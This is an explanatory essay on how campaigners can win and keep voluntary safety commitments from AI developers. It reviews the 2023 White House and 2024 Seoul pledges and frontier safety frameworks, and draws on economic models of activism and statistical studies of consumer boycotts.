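# Confrontation or collaboration: how to win lasting safety commitments from AI companies

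## Safety commitments and the two ways of seeking them

A safety commitment is a company's public promise to do or refrain from something when the law does not require it. Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made a number of these promises, such as to test models for dangerous abilities before release or to protect them from theft. Laws on these matters are recent and cover only some places, so people who worry about these systems have put much of their effort into the companies themselves. They can threaten a company's business or reputation until it agrees, but they can also work with it and try to make agreement easy.

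A campaign group or funder with limited money has to choose between confrontation and collaboration, and each has a known drawback. *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024) presented a new nonprofit that would put public pressure on AI companies, and warned that some philanthropic institutions would find such work difficult to fund "due to reputational and strategic concerns". Working with companies carries a different risk. Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2024), economists who study campaigns by nonprofit groups, note that some researchers see these groups as vulnerable to "corporate capture". A group that depends on a company's goodwill may stop asking for things the company dislikes.

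### Threats, help and the ground between

Confrontation means harming a company, or threatening to, until it agrees to a demand. The harm may come from a boycott, a protest, a hostile shareholder vote, a lawsuit or public shaming. Collaboration means seeking the same change through private talks, technical help, joint standards or praise, without the group itself making threats. Investors who do this call it engagement.

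The last part of that definition matters because somebody else may be making the threat. A moderate group can negotiate politely while protesters demonstrate outside, and the company may be listening mainly because of the protesters. Scholars of social movements call it a radical flank effect when a more confrontational group changes the support or bargaining power of a moderate group in the same movement. The protesters may help the moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by discrediting the whole cause.

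Pure cases of either strategy are hard to find. The Midas Project comes close to being purely confrontational. Its first big campaign, in June 2024, targeted Cognition, a start-up that sells an AI agent that writes and runs code on its own. The group asked supporters to sign a petition and spread the word on social media until Cognition published a safety policy based on testing. But the campaign had begun with private emails, which Cognition did not answer. Two years later, Johnston was taking a much less confrontational approach, drawing attention to a joint statement by staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind and calling the agreement among such rivals "striking" (Fortune, 2026).

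METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes a mostly collaborative approach. Its web page *Published company policies* offers developers example drafts of safety policies and invites them to get in touch. But the index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also names the companies that promised to publish such a policy and have not done so. METR says its aim is dialogue and comparison, though a company on that list may well see the listing as pressure.

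The campaigners who persuaded food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens deliberately combined confrontation with collaboration. They are best known for public pressure, but according to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of this work, they cooperated with companies wherever they could. They spent a decade getting to know the decision makers at large food companies and finding supporters of reform inside each one. So for most groups, the practical decision is how soon to go public and whether to leave the threats to someone else.

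The essay *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* warns that an AI developer that publishes a decent but inadequate safety policy may draw more criticism than it did when it had none. Other developers would then have a reason to publish nothing. The essay tentatively suggests a balance of "carrots and sticks", which again puts the campaigner between confrontation and collaboration.

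### What counts as success

Campaigners tend to announce a victory when a company agrees to their demand. This agreement is a concession, whether or not the company later acts on it. The company fulfils the commitment when it does what it promised by the date it gave. A commitment is durable if the company still keeps it after public attention has faded and keeping it has become a burden.

If a restaurant chain promises in 2016 to buy only cage-free eggs by 2025, the concession is visible immediately. Nobody can confirm fulfilment until 2025, although the chain's orders before then give some indication. Durability becomes clear only when the price of cage-free eggs jumps and the chain keeps buying them. For an AI developer that has promised to test every model before release, the comparable moment might be when a rival is about to launch first.

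There is therefore plenty of early evidence about concessions, but evidence about whether they last comes late, if at all. Johnston cited the egg pledges as a model for AI campaigns but conceded in a footnote that how far companies would fulfil them "remains an open question". AI companies can also make commitments that don't last. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared the wording of successive versions of developers' safety policies and found that three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment.

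### What AI companies have promised

The first large set of promises came out of the White House. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, whose full text appears in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. The companies promised to:

1. have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find faults, a practice known as red-teaming;
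2. work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or other means of identifying AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
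7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the commitments are firm, but others are barely promises. The seventh item includes a commitment "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is difficult to say what would breach that. To score the companies, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had to break the eight items into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They also point out that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the companies. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, published by GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, notes that the commitments do not explain how red-teaming results will affect the decision to release a model. As the commitments are written, a company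 could test a model, publish alarming results and release the model anyway.

Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful than GPT-4 and anything else on the market in July 2023. Wang and colleagues record that, for the eight companies that joined that September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model. The commitments also set no deadlines, and the companies intended them to lapse once regulation covered the same issues. The White House's September fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described them as a "bridge to government action".

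The second set came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen signatories included companies from China, France and the United Arab Emirates. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, is more demanding than the first set. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe how it would stay below them. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring the risk under the threshold.

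Unlike the White House text, the Seoul text includes a date and a consequence. But the signatories also noted that their approaches "may evolve in the future", and promised to explain any such change publicly. A company can therefore loosen its policy without breaking the letter of that clause, if it gives its reasons.

The documents promised at Seoul are generally called frontier safety frameworks. Each is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines a "High" level of biological capability as meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological threat. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework. All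 twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades the companies, found that leading developers had published fuller frameworks but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

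The table shows who has signed or published what. Its sources are Wang and colleagues for the White House rounds, AGORA and MLex (2025) for the Seoul commitments, and METR for the frameworks.

| Commitment | Companies |
|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House, September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
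| White House, July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
| Seoul, additions by February 2025 | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |
| Framework published by December 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |

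The law now requires some of what companies used to commit to voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). If they change it materially, they must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI take on similar duties. Much of what goes into a California framework is still voluntary, since each developer chooses its own thresholds. OpenAI (2026) now keeps one document for legal requirements and another, its older Preparedness Framework, that also covers practices beyond those requirements, which remain commitments in the strict sense.

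### Why the evidence is hard to read

Success rates don't show which strategy works better, because campaigners do not pick companies at random (the selection problem). When a reader asked why The Midas Project had started with Cognition rather than one of the giants that train the largest models, Johnston replied that the group wanted to win and that Cognition was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". Johnston added that animal welfare groups had grown in the same way, starting with local restaurants that served foie gras and working up to McDonald's. This is a sensible way to campaign, but it distorts the success rate. Suppose that out of 100 companies, 20 would agree to any firm request and 80 would refuse whatever anyone did. A group that chooses its targets well approaches 20 companies, 18 of them from the willing group, and reports a success rate of 90%. If it had picked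 20 companies at random, it would have won over about four, or 20%. The tactic is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of targets.

The bias can also favor collaboration. If a group talks first and threatens only the companies that refuse, it confronts the hard cases and collaborates with companies that were willing to meet, so confrontation will look less effective than it is. A raw comparison of the two success rates could therefore mislead in either direction, and it is hard to tell which without knowing how the groups chose their targets.

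Much of that choosing is hidden from outsiders. Fioretti and colleagues focused on the timing of campaigns because it is one of the few things about nonprofit groups that outsiders can observe. Private conversations with a company usually leave no trace if they fail, or if they succeed and the company presents the change as its own idea.

The people who count commitments often have a stake in the totals as well. Johnston argued that pressure can reach companies that sell mainly to other businesses, citing 586 commitments "secured from food manufacturers". The figure comes from Chicken Watch, a tracker that animal welfare groups maintain. Calling a commitment "secured" amounts to claiming that the campaign caused it. Governments also use the word this way. The White House announced that it had secured the 2023 pledges, but in the same fact sheets it described them as commitments that the companies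 "have chosen to undertake".

Some companies would have acted anyway. The central promise of the Seoul summit was to publish a safety framework, and three of the sixteen companies that made it (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Wang and colleagues make the related complaint that the public record offers little way to tell whether the White House pledges changed any company's conduct. The same difficulty arises with the egg campaigns, since a Michigan ban on battery cages and an earlier one in the European Union were pushing producers in the direction the campaigners wanted.

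### Why eggs, climate and boycotts

The AI record alone is too thin to settle much. The oldest of these promises dates from 2023, only twenty companies signed the Seoul text, and many of the pledges have no deadline after which they could be called broken. There is more evidence from older campaigns. Researchers can look up whether the target of a boycott gave in and what happened to its share price. Companies publish the votes on shareholder climate resolutions, and many also report their emissions. Hundreds of food companies set a year by which they would go cage-free, and whether a hen is in a cage is not open to interpretation.

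AI campaigners were drawing on these precedents before they had results of their own. Harris (2023), in *Corporate campaigns work*, urged people in AI safety to learn from the animal movement, and Johnston modelled The Midas Project on the egg campaigns the following year. But success rates from the egg campaigns may overstate what the same tactics could achieve with AI developers. Outcomes that researchers can count are also outcomes that campaigners can check, and a company that expects someone to check has more reason to keep its word. A promise to keep a model's risks below a threshold the company set itself leaves far more room for interpretation than a promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

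## Theory: why a company gives in, and why it later keeps or breaks its word

Economists have built formal models of how companies respond to campaigners. A company first decides whether to make a promise and later whether to keep it. Even a company that made its promise sincerely may later decide to break it.

### The threat and the cost of giving in

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, model a campaign as a take-it-or-leave-it offer (a journal published the paper in 2007). The campaigner makes a demand, promises a reward if the company meets it, and threatens harm if the company refuses. The reward might be public praise or a seal of approval. The harm might be a boycott or a protest, but also something less obvious, such as trouble hiring students. Write h for the harm, r for the reward and c for the profit that the company would lose by conceding.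 The company concedes when

h + r ≥ c.

Baron and Diermeier liken this to extortion, because the company ends up worse off than before whether it agrees or refuses. A campaigner who knows c will raise the demand until the company is only just willing to accept. That wins the largest possible concession but leaves no margin if the threat later weakens.

Threatened harm is rarely certain, so the company has to multiply it by the chance that it will happen. In a made-up example, a campaign has a 0.3 chance of doing $40 million of damage, so the expected damage is $12 million. Meeting the demand would cost $10 million and the campaigner offers no reward, so the company concedes because that costs less than the expected damage.

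Two years later, newspapers have stopped covering the issue and the campaigner is busy elsewhere. The chance of damage has fallen to 0.1, so the company's expected loss from the threat is now $4 million. If the company has spent nothing so far, keeping the promise still costs $10 million, and it breaks its word. But if it has already spent $7 million on equipment that it can't resell, keeping the promise costs only another $3 million, and it does so.

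So before the company spends anything, it will keep its promise only while the chance of damage is at least 0.25. Once it has spent the $7 million, the chance need only be 0.075. The timing of the expense therefore matters, because a distant deadline lets a company put off spending until attention has faded. Some promises never build up a sunk cost because the expense recurs. A company that has agreed to pay more for an ingredient, for example, can go back to the cheap one with its next order.

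Campaigners can also raise the chance that a company will suffer damage if it breaks an agreement. Courts can seldom enforce these agreements. The Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an environmental group that supplies many of Baron and Diermeier's examples, wanted enforceable ones, but no company would sign. RAN could resume its campaign if a company broke its word, but it first had to know about the breach. After Home Depot agreed to phase out wood from old-growth forests, RAN trained volunteers to recognise such wood and sent them through the aisles. Citigroup, which RAN had targeted for financing destructive projects in poor countries, agreed to send RAN confidential data every quarter.

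By 2005 RAN had not needed to restart a campaign, which may mean that the threat worked or that RAN missed some breaches. It expected each campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, and it planned to run no more than three at a time. A company that signed long ago might reasonably doubt that a group with such limited capacity would campaign against it again.

### Which companies campaigners choose

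Campaigns cost the campaigner money as well, so the model predicts that campaigners will target companies that are likely to yield, easy to hurt and able to change cheaply, on issues where a win matters. These are not always the worst offenders. When RAN wanted an American carmaker to act on climate change, it picked Ford, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had one prominent brand to attack, while General Motors had many. Ford's chairman was also thought to be sympathetic, and other groups were already pressing the company.

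A company without a famous brand is harder to hurt, but campaigners can sometimes reach it through its customers. RAN put pressure on the timber company Boise Cascade by first persuading Kinko's, Home Depot and Lowe's to stop selling old-growth products. Lowe's gave in before RAN had run any advertisements.

In the model, campaigners also threaten more harm when they think the company is more likely to give in, but the reward they offer need not change. This is because they have to carry out the threat only if the company refuses, whereas they owe the reward if it agrees. In Baron and Diermeier's worked case, if harm and reward are equally expensive to deliver and the company has a 50% chance of responding to pressure, the best campaign offers as much reward as it threatens harm. At 80%, the reward is the same but the threatened harm is four times as large. Companies most likely to concede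 should therefore face the harshest campaigns, so a study comparing harsh campaigns with gentle ones would overestimate the effect of harshness. Baron and Diermeier warn that research on campaigns has to correct for this selection.

Looking soft invites a campaign, so a company has a motive to fight regulators and shareholder resolutions simply to look tough. Alternatively, it can improve before anyone asks. In the worked case, a voluntary change less than half as large as the campaign's eventual demand can be enough to prevent the campaign, but only if the company trusts the campaigner to stay away. If the campaigner will treat the improvement as a new starting point and ask for more, the company does better to do nothing. This is the formal version of the worry that an AI developer with a decent but inadequate safety policy may attract more criticism than one with no policy. Baron and Diermeier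 add that one group's restraint does not bind the others. Starbucks accommodated moderate groups early, and more radical ones then targeted it.

### When a rival has not agreed

If the company in the example has a competitor and concedes alone, it has to raise its prices and loses customers to the rival, so conceding costs it $25 million. Even at the height of the campaign the threat is worth only $12 million, so the company refuses. If both companies concede together, neither loses customers to the other and both can pass on part of the expense. Conceding then costs each of them $5 million, and they accept. The same campaign can therefore fail or succeed depending on whether the rival also concedes. An AI developer that fears a competitor will release first faces the same kind of calculation.

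Baron and Diermeier point out that conceding first hurts a company less if it expects its rivals to be targeted next. Going first may even be an advantage, since RAN asked each new target in an industry to do more than the last. A company that has conceded also has a reason to persuade its rivals to do the same. After Citigroup gave in, its chief executive offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, RAN's next targets, and urge them to follow. Citigroup had held out for three years, while Bank of America conceded at once and JP Morgan Chase after a year. We can't tell from the model alone how much the calls contributed.

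Companies may also respond to pressure by agreeing on a common standard. During the same campaign, Citigroup and three other banks drew up the Equator Principles, rules for financing projects in sensitive areas. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) reports that 80 banks in 34 countries were applying them a decade later.

A joint promise has its own weakness, because either company may gain by quietly dropping out while the other stays bound. The company that dropped out would save its $5 million and might take another $10 million in business from its rival. A threat worth $12 million would not outweigh a $15 million gain. Joint standards therefore need someone to check compliance, and rivals at least have a motive to help.

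### The case for working with the company

Threats make it harder for a company to refuse a demand, while collaboration can make it easier to agree. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) describes a cooperative activist as one who uses expertise to find benefits in a change or lends the company legitimacy. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, began working with Walmart in 2005 and opened an office in the company's home town two years later. Baron and colleagues also count 48 projects the group ran with McDonald's to reduce its effect on the environment. They argue that companies value such partners partly as protection from harsher groups.

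If an outside expert shows the company in the example how to meet the demand for $3 million instead of $10 million, even the faded threat of $4 million is enough to make it keep its word. If the expert finds a change that pays for itself, the company needs no threat and has no reason to reverse it. A company usually knows more than its critics do about which measures are cheap, so it helps if the two sides share information. The company will probably tell its critics more if it does not expect what it says to appear in the press.

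Managers who already want the change also lower its net cost, since they count part of the result as a benefit. But they can't always deliver it. Ford, under a chairman who supported environmental causes, pledged to improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25% by 2005, then dropped the goal when demand for large vehicles surged. And if a demand would cost $10 million, with no cheaper way to meet it, a helpful adviser with no threat behind it will get either nothing or the cheap part of what it wanted.

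### Selling up or staying to vote

Investors who dislike what a company does can sell their shares, or keep them and vote. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares these strategies. "Exit" covers selling shares (divestment) and boycotting products, and "voice" means staying and voting or talking to management. Voice includes hostile shareholder votes, so it isn't the same as collaboration.

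In the model, a company pollutes unless it pays a fixed sum to clean up. Some investors care a little about other people's gains and losses as well as their own. The paper's example is DuPont, which in 1984 chose to release a toxic chemical into the Ohio River rather than incinerate it. Incineration would have cost $19 million, and the pollution did an estimated $350 million of damage.

The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so its share of the cost would have been $3.8 million. It would have voted for incineration only if it gave strangers' welfare slightly more than 1% of the weight it gave its own. This calculation is hypothetical, and Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have lost 19 cents. Everyone else would have gained a net $331 million, so an investor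 with almost any concern for other people would have voted for incineration. If most shareholders are like this investor and the vote is binding, the company cleans up.

Exit does worse because when concerned investors sell, the share price dips and less concerned investors buy. If half of all investors shun polluting companies, fewer than half of the companies clean up. Exit also takes much more altruism. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody would divest unless some investors were willing to give up 19 cents for a social gain of about $4.70. With a vote, it is enough that most investors would give up the same amount for a gain of $331 million.

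Boycotts have the same problem, since the shunned product gets cheaper and other customers buy it. Boycotters are also tempted to go back to the cheaper, dirtier product once a company has changed, and a company that foresees this has less reason to change. Broccardo and colleagues think refusing to work for a company is more likely to succeed than a consumer boycott, at least where the workers are highly qualified and hard to replace.

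This result depends on the strong assumptions that shareholders own small pieces of many companies, that they know the costs and the harms, and that most of them care at least slightly about others. If most care only about money, a vote will fail, though divestment by a committed minority may still have some effect. The vote also has to bind the managers, but American shareholders can mostly pass only advisory resolutions. Voting is no use where one person holds a majority of the votes, as Broccardo and colleagues note of Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook.

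Even a promise backed by a binding shareholder vote may not survive a change of owner. Suppose a company is worth $100 million if it pollutes and $90 million if it doesn't, and its shareholders have voted to stop polluting. A bidder who doesn't care about pollution can buy it for $95 million, reverse the decision and gain $5 million. Shareholders who do care will sell too, because each holds too few shares to stop the bid and would get a worse price by holding out. Legal defences against takeovers make this harder in the United States.

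Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, makes the main objection in the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *Corporate Governance, the Depth of Altruism and the Polyphony of Voice* (2021). The 19 cents is so small because only one company has to change. On the issues that matter most, such as climate change, whole industries have to change, and diversification no longer protects the investor from a substantial loss. Gordon doubts that many shareholders are altruistic enough to accept such a loss, and adds that those who are may disagree about what they want.

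*Exit versus Voice* partly answers Gordon's objection. A thousand votes like DuPont's would cost the small investor $190 but do a thousand times as much good as one, so the balance between cost and good stays the same. This holds as long as each extra dollar lost hurts no more than the last, which is plausible for $190 but much less so for a large part of someone's savings. For economy-wide changes, the objection seems right.

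Investors also may not think this way at all. In experiments reported in *The moral preferences of investors* (Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues, 2025), people bid real money for shares in invented companies, some of which gave part of their profits to charity. Participants paid about 61 cents extra for each dollar given, whether or not the donation depended on their buying the share. They seem to have wanted to own a virtuous company more than to make a difference. Such investors might well sell a polluter's shares when voting would do more good, though the experiments tested buying, not voting.

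Broccardo and colleagues concede that exit is better at attracting news coverage and changing people's minds. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, a boycott that barely reduces sales can still be a serious threat if it damages the company's reputation. RAN avoided the word "boycott" because it had found that proving to companies that a campaign had reduced their sales was too difficult.

### Predictions to test

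If these models are roughly right, the record of real campaigns should show several patterns:

- Companies with exposed brands and cheap ways to comply should concede most often. Since campaigners prefer such targets, success rates should be high, and should fall when campaigners move on to harder ones.
- Concessions should cluster within an industry. The first company should hold out longest, unless it expects its rivals to be next.
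- Companies should break promises most often when the deadline is far off, the expense recurs and nobody is checking. Early spending that a company can't recover should make a promise last.
- Collaboration without any threat should win mainly cheap measures. Those should last well, while expensive ones should be rare or give way once they start to hurt.
- Divestment should achieve little by way of the share price, and votes should achieve more when managers have something to lose. An early test by Saint-Jean (2025), in *Exit or Voice?*, which studied American mutual funds, fits this fairly well. Voting and engagement were generally effective, especially when directors faced re-election, while the threat to sell worked mainly at companies where the chief executive's wealth depended heavily on the share price.

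The threat-and-cost model would be hardest to reconcile with companies that keep expensive promises for years when nobody is watching and breaking them would waste no earlier investment. Such cases would suggest that managers' convictions or habits matter more than the model implies.

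## What statistical studies of boycotts found

Boycotts are better documented than most confrontational tactics because activists have to announce them. Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, built a data set of American boycotts from 1990 to 2005. Research assistants searched five national newspapers for the word "boycott", kept the cases aimed at publicly traded companies, and recorded who had called each boycott and why. Religious grievances account for 23% of the cases, racial discrimination for 13% and the environment for 11%.

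### How many targets gave in

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, asked why some boycott targets concede and others don't. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* quotes a summary of the results by Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 (37%) conceded.

People more often hear that one boycott in four succeeds. The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a press release about King's next study, gives "about 25 percent". But King wrote in the study that, according to past research, "at least a quarter" of prominent boycotts succeed, so 25 percent is a minimum.

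Both figures depend on what counts as a concession. King counted one when a company publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands within six months. In 2001, for example, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with the company's logo in gold on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced plans to raise its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35%. King's measure treats the two alike, although the withdrawal took effect immediately and the spending plan would take years and need someone to check it.

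In the 2008 study, media attention raised the odds of a concession, especially when the company's reputation had recently fallen. According to the Kellogg summary, an earlier fall in sales made no significant difference. King's explanation is that a company with a damaged image wants to prevent further harm, while one with a secure image can hold out. This fits the threat-and-cost model, since the same bad publicity threatens more harm to a company whose reputation is already damaged.

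King studied the question again in 2011 with a somewhat larger sample. Companies were again more likely to concede when newspapers wrote more about the boycott, and it made no difference whether the articles were favourable to the company. Endorsements by public figures helped too, and organisations with a large membership did better than small ones.

Companies were less likely to concede when a boycott targeted several of them. This is some evidence against the idea that rivals find it easier to give in together, but it isn't a clean test, because some boycotts targeted companies in quite different businesses, and targeting two rivals is not the same as offering them a joint deal.

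### Market disruption and mediated disruption

*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) describes two ways a boycott can hurt a company. Market disruption damages the company's ability to obtain and use resources such as revenue and capital. Mediated disruption damages its image through third parties, chiefly the news media. The study covers 133 boycotts of 189 companies, 177 of which had complete enough data to analyse.

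King measured market disruption by the share price. Share prices move every day for all sorts of reasons, so the method first estimates how a company's shares usually move with the market, using the 239 days before the boycott. It then compares the actual return with the one this relationship predicts:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the company's usual daily return when the market is flat, and b is how strongly its shares follow the market. Suppose a is zero and b is 1. If the market rises by 1% on the day of the announcement and the company's shares rise by only 0.4%, the abnormal return is −0.6%. King added up the abnormal returns for that day and the day after, and left out cases in which other major news, such as an earnings report, came out on either day.

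The average target lost 0.46% (a table in the same paper has 0.43%). For a company worth $10 billion, that is $46 million. But the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, so many targets' shares must have risen. Larger companies lost more, and companies with plenty of spare cash lost less. King found no detectable effect on this first reaction from anything recorded about the activists, including the size of their organisation and whether they held a demonstration or involved a celebrity.

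Activists had far more influence over mediated disruption, which King measured by counting newspaper articles after the initial announcement. Large organisations got more than ten times as much coverage as informal groups, and celebrity support almost quadrupled coverage. Demonstrations also seemed to help, although the effect was statistically significant only after King adjusted for the kind of company.

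These multiples start from a very low base. The average target received 0.59 further articles, so at least four in ten received none, and no target received more than six.

Where coverage did continue, it could hurt the share price as well. King looked at each later day on which a newspaper mentioned the boycott and found that the shares did worse if many articles had already appeared. Each earlier article took between 0.49 and 0.70 percentage points off that day's return, depending on the model. The Kellogg School's press release instead reported an average fall of 0.7% for every day of coverage, but in King's model an additional day of coverage under average conditions goes with a small rise of 0.37%. Shares did 2.77 percentage points worse when the boycott had received the maximum amount of earlier coverage rather than the average amount.

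The 1997 boycott of Disney shows the whole sequence. The National Hispanic Media Coalition, an advocacy group with over a million members, accused the company of hiring too few Latino executives, and local politicians endorsed the boycott. All the newspapers in the study covered it. Disney's sales stayed strong, but its shares fell 3.48% below the expected level as the coverage went on, and Disney eventually announced that it would promote eight Latinos to top positions. Three years later, an organisation of parents of murdered children called a boycott of the fashion company Benetton for using death row inmates as models. The organisation couldn't keep the newspapers interested, and Benetton's brand suffered almost no harm.

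King concluded that companies concede mainly because of media coverage. A falling share price also predicted concessions slightly, but this link was no longer statistically significant once King controlled for coverage. That change is weak evidence against a separate effect of the share price, because the estimated effect is the same size in both calculations and close to the threshold of significance in both. Coverage is clearly associated with concessions, but the share price may matter in its own right.

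### Why a good reputation both protects and exposes a company

King ranked companies by their scores in *Fortune* magazine's list of most admired companies. When activists announced a boycott, the shares of companies in the top group did about 2.6 percentage points better than those of companies that were not on the list. Investors seem to worry less about a boycott of an admired company, perhaps because they expect its managers to cope. Some highly ranked companies with spare cash may even have gained at first. King suggests that a boycott can alert investors to practices that they welcome but activists dislike, such as keeping labour costs low.

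But companies in the top group also attracted roughly four times as much further coverage as unranked ones. Journalists already write about famous companies, and an accusation against a well-regarded one makes a better story because it contradicts what people expect. The Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, relied on this when it called a boycott of Heinz over the dolphins that died in nets set for its StarKist tuna. The institute's director did not expect the boycott to reduce Heinz's revenue noticeably. The aim was to make people think of a company that wanted to seem health-conscious and caring as the world's largest slaughterer of dolphins.

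A good reputation therefore helps a company in the first two days but becomes a liability if the story continues. In the press release, King advised highly regarded companies to concede early. In his data, however, top-ranked companies were no more likely to concede than unranked ones, and size made no significant difference either. The theory predicted that companies with exposed brands would concede most often. The support for that is indirect, since exposed companies attract coverage and coverage is associated with concessions.

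Campaigners seem to understand the value of a respectable target. *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) found that companies with a reputation for social responsibility were more likely to face a boycott. This raises the selection problem again. King tried to correct for it by estimating each company's chance of becoming a target, using the country's 500 largest public companies as a comparison. The results for share prices and coverage hardly changed. However, the correction can only use information in the data, such as a company's size, ranking and past boycotts, so it misses private considerations such as the sympathies of Ford's chairman.

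### Good works in place of the demand

A company can also answer a boycott without addressing the demand. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) counted the press releases that 221 boycott targets from the same years put out about good works, such as disaster relief, support for schools and sponsorship of the arts. The average target put out 2.42 in the six months before the boycott and 3.37 in the six months after. To check whether this was a general trend, McDonnell and King matched each target with a company of similar size, reputation and number of earlier releases that wasn't boycotted. Among those companies, the average fell slightly, from 2.61 to about 2.4.

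None of the releases that followed a boycott mentioned it. McDonnell and King think companies left it out deliberately, because answering an accusation repeats it, while news of a donation to a school gives people something else to connect with the company. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of such announcements. Habit mattered too. A highly ranked company that had issued none of these releases before the boycott had an 8% chance of issuing at least four afterwards, compared with a little over 50% for one that had issued ten.

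Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving* presents the finding as a rise in corporate philanthropy of up to 30%. That goes beyond the evidence, because McDonnell and King counted announcements rather than total spending. The announcements were no more likely than before to report a donation, and the donations were no larger. More announcements could still mean more giving overall, but nobody measured whether they did.

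In an earlier draft, McDonnell and King found practically no correlation between conceding to a boycott and publicising more good works. These announcements may still help a company that refuses, since targets that increased them were less likely to drop in *Fortune*'s ranking over the next two years. An AI developer under pressure to accept outside audits could similarly announce a grant for safety research, and might recover some of its reputation without accepting an audit.

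Some gestures lead to further reform. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change* describes research in which King, McDonnell and the sociologist Sarah Soule followed 300 large companies over many years. The companies that activists targeted most often were the most likely to make first responses that led to more extensive changes later. These responses included setting up a board committee on social responsibility and publishing regular reports on the subject. King said such companies create "a real pathway for change inside the organization". Unlike a press release, a committee keeps meeting after the boycott ends and gives the next campaigner somebody to talk to.

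### Sales usually recover, but not always

King began the 2011 research by asking why companies respond to boycotts if boycotts don't change what people buy. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King says that the typical boycott has little effect on sales revenue. Newer data on purchases mostly support this. The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* describes research by Danye Wang, an accounting professor who used data on store visits and card payments at more than 500 companies between 2018 and 2020. Wang found that consumer pressure rarely succeeds because shopping habits are so hard to change. Shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power over a company.

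Boycotts can also provoke "buycotts", in which people who side with the company buy more of its products. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* describes research by Jura Liaukonyte, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu on Goya, an American food brand whose chief executive praised President Trump in 2020. Opponents called for a boycott and supporters for a buycott. Goya's sales rose by about 22% but were back to normal within three weeks.

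Bud Light is the best-known exception. Conservatives stopped buying the beer in 2023 after its maker ran a promotion with a transgender influencer, and sales fell by more than a quarter in the following months. Drinkers could switch to a very similar beer at about the same price, so they avoided most of the sacrifice that a boycott normally involves.

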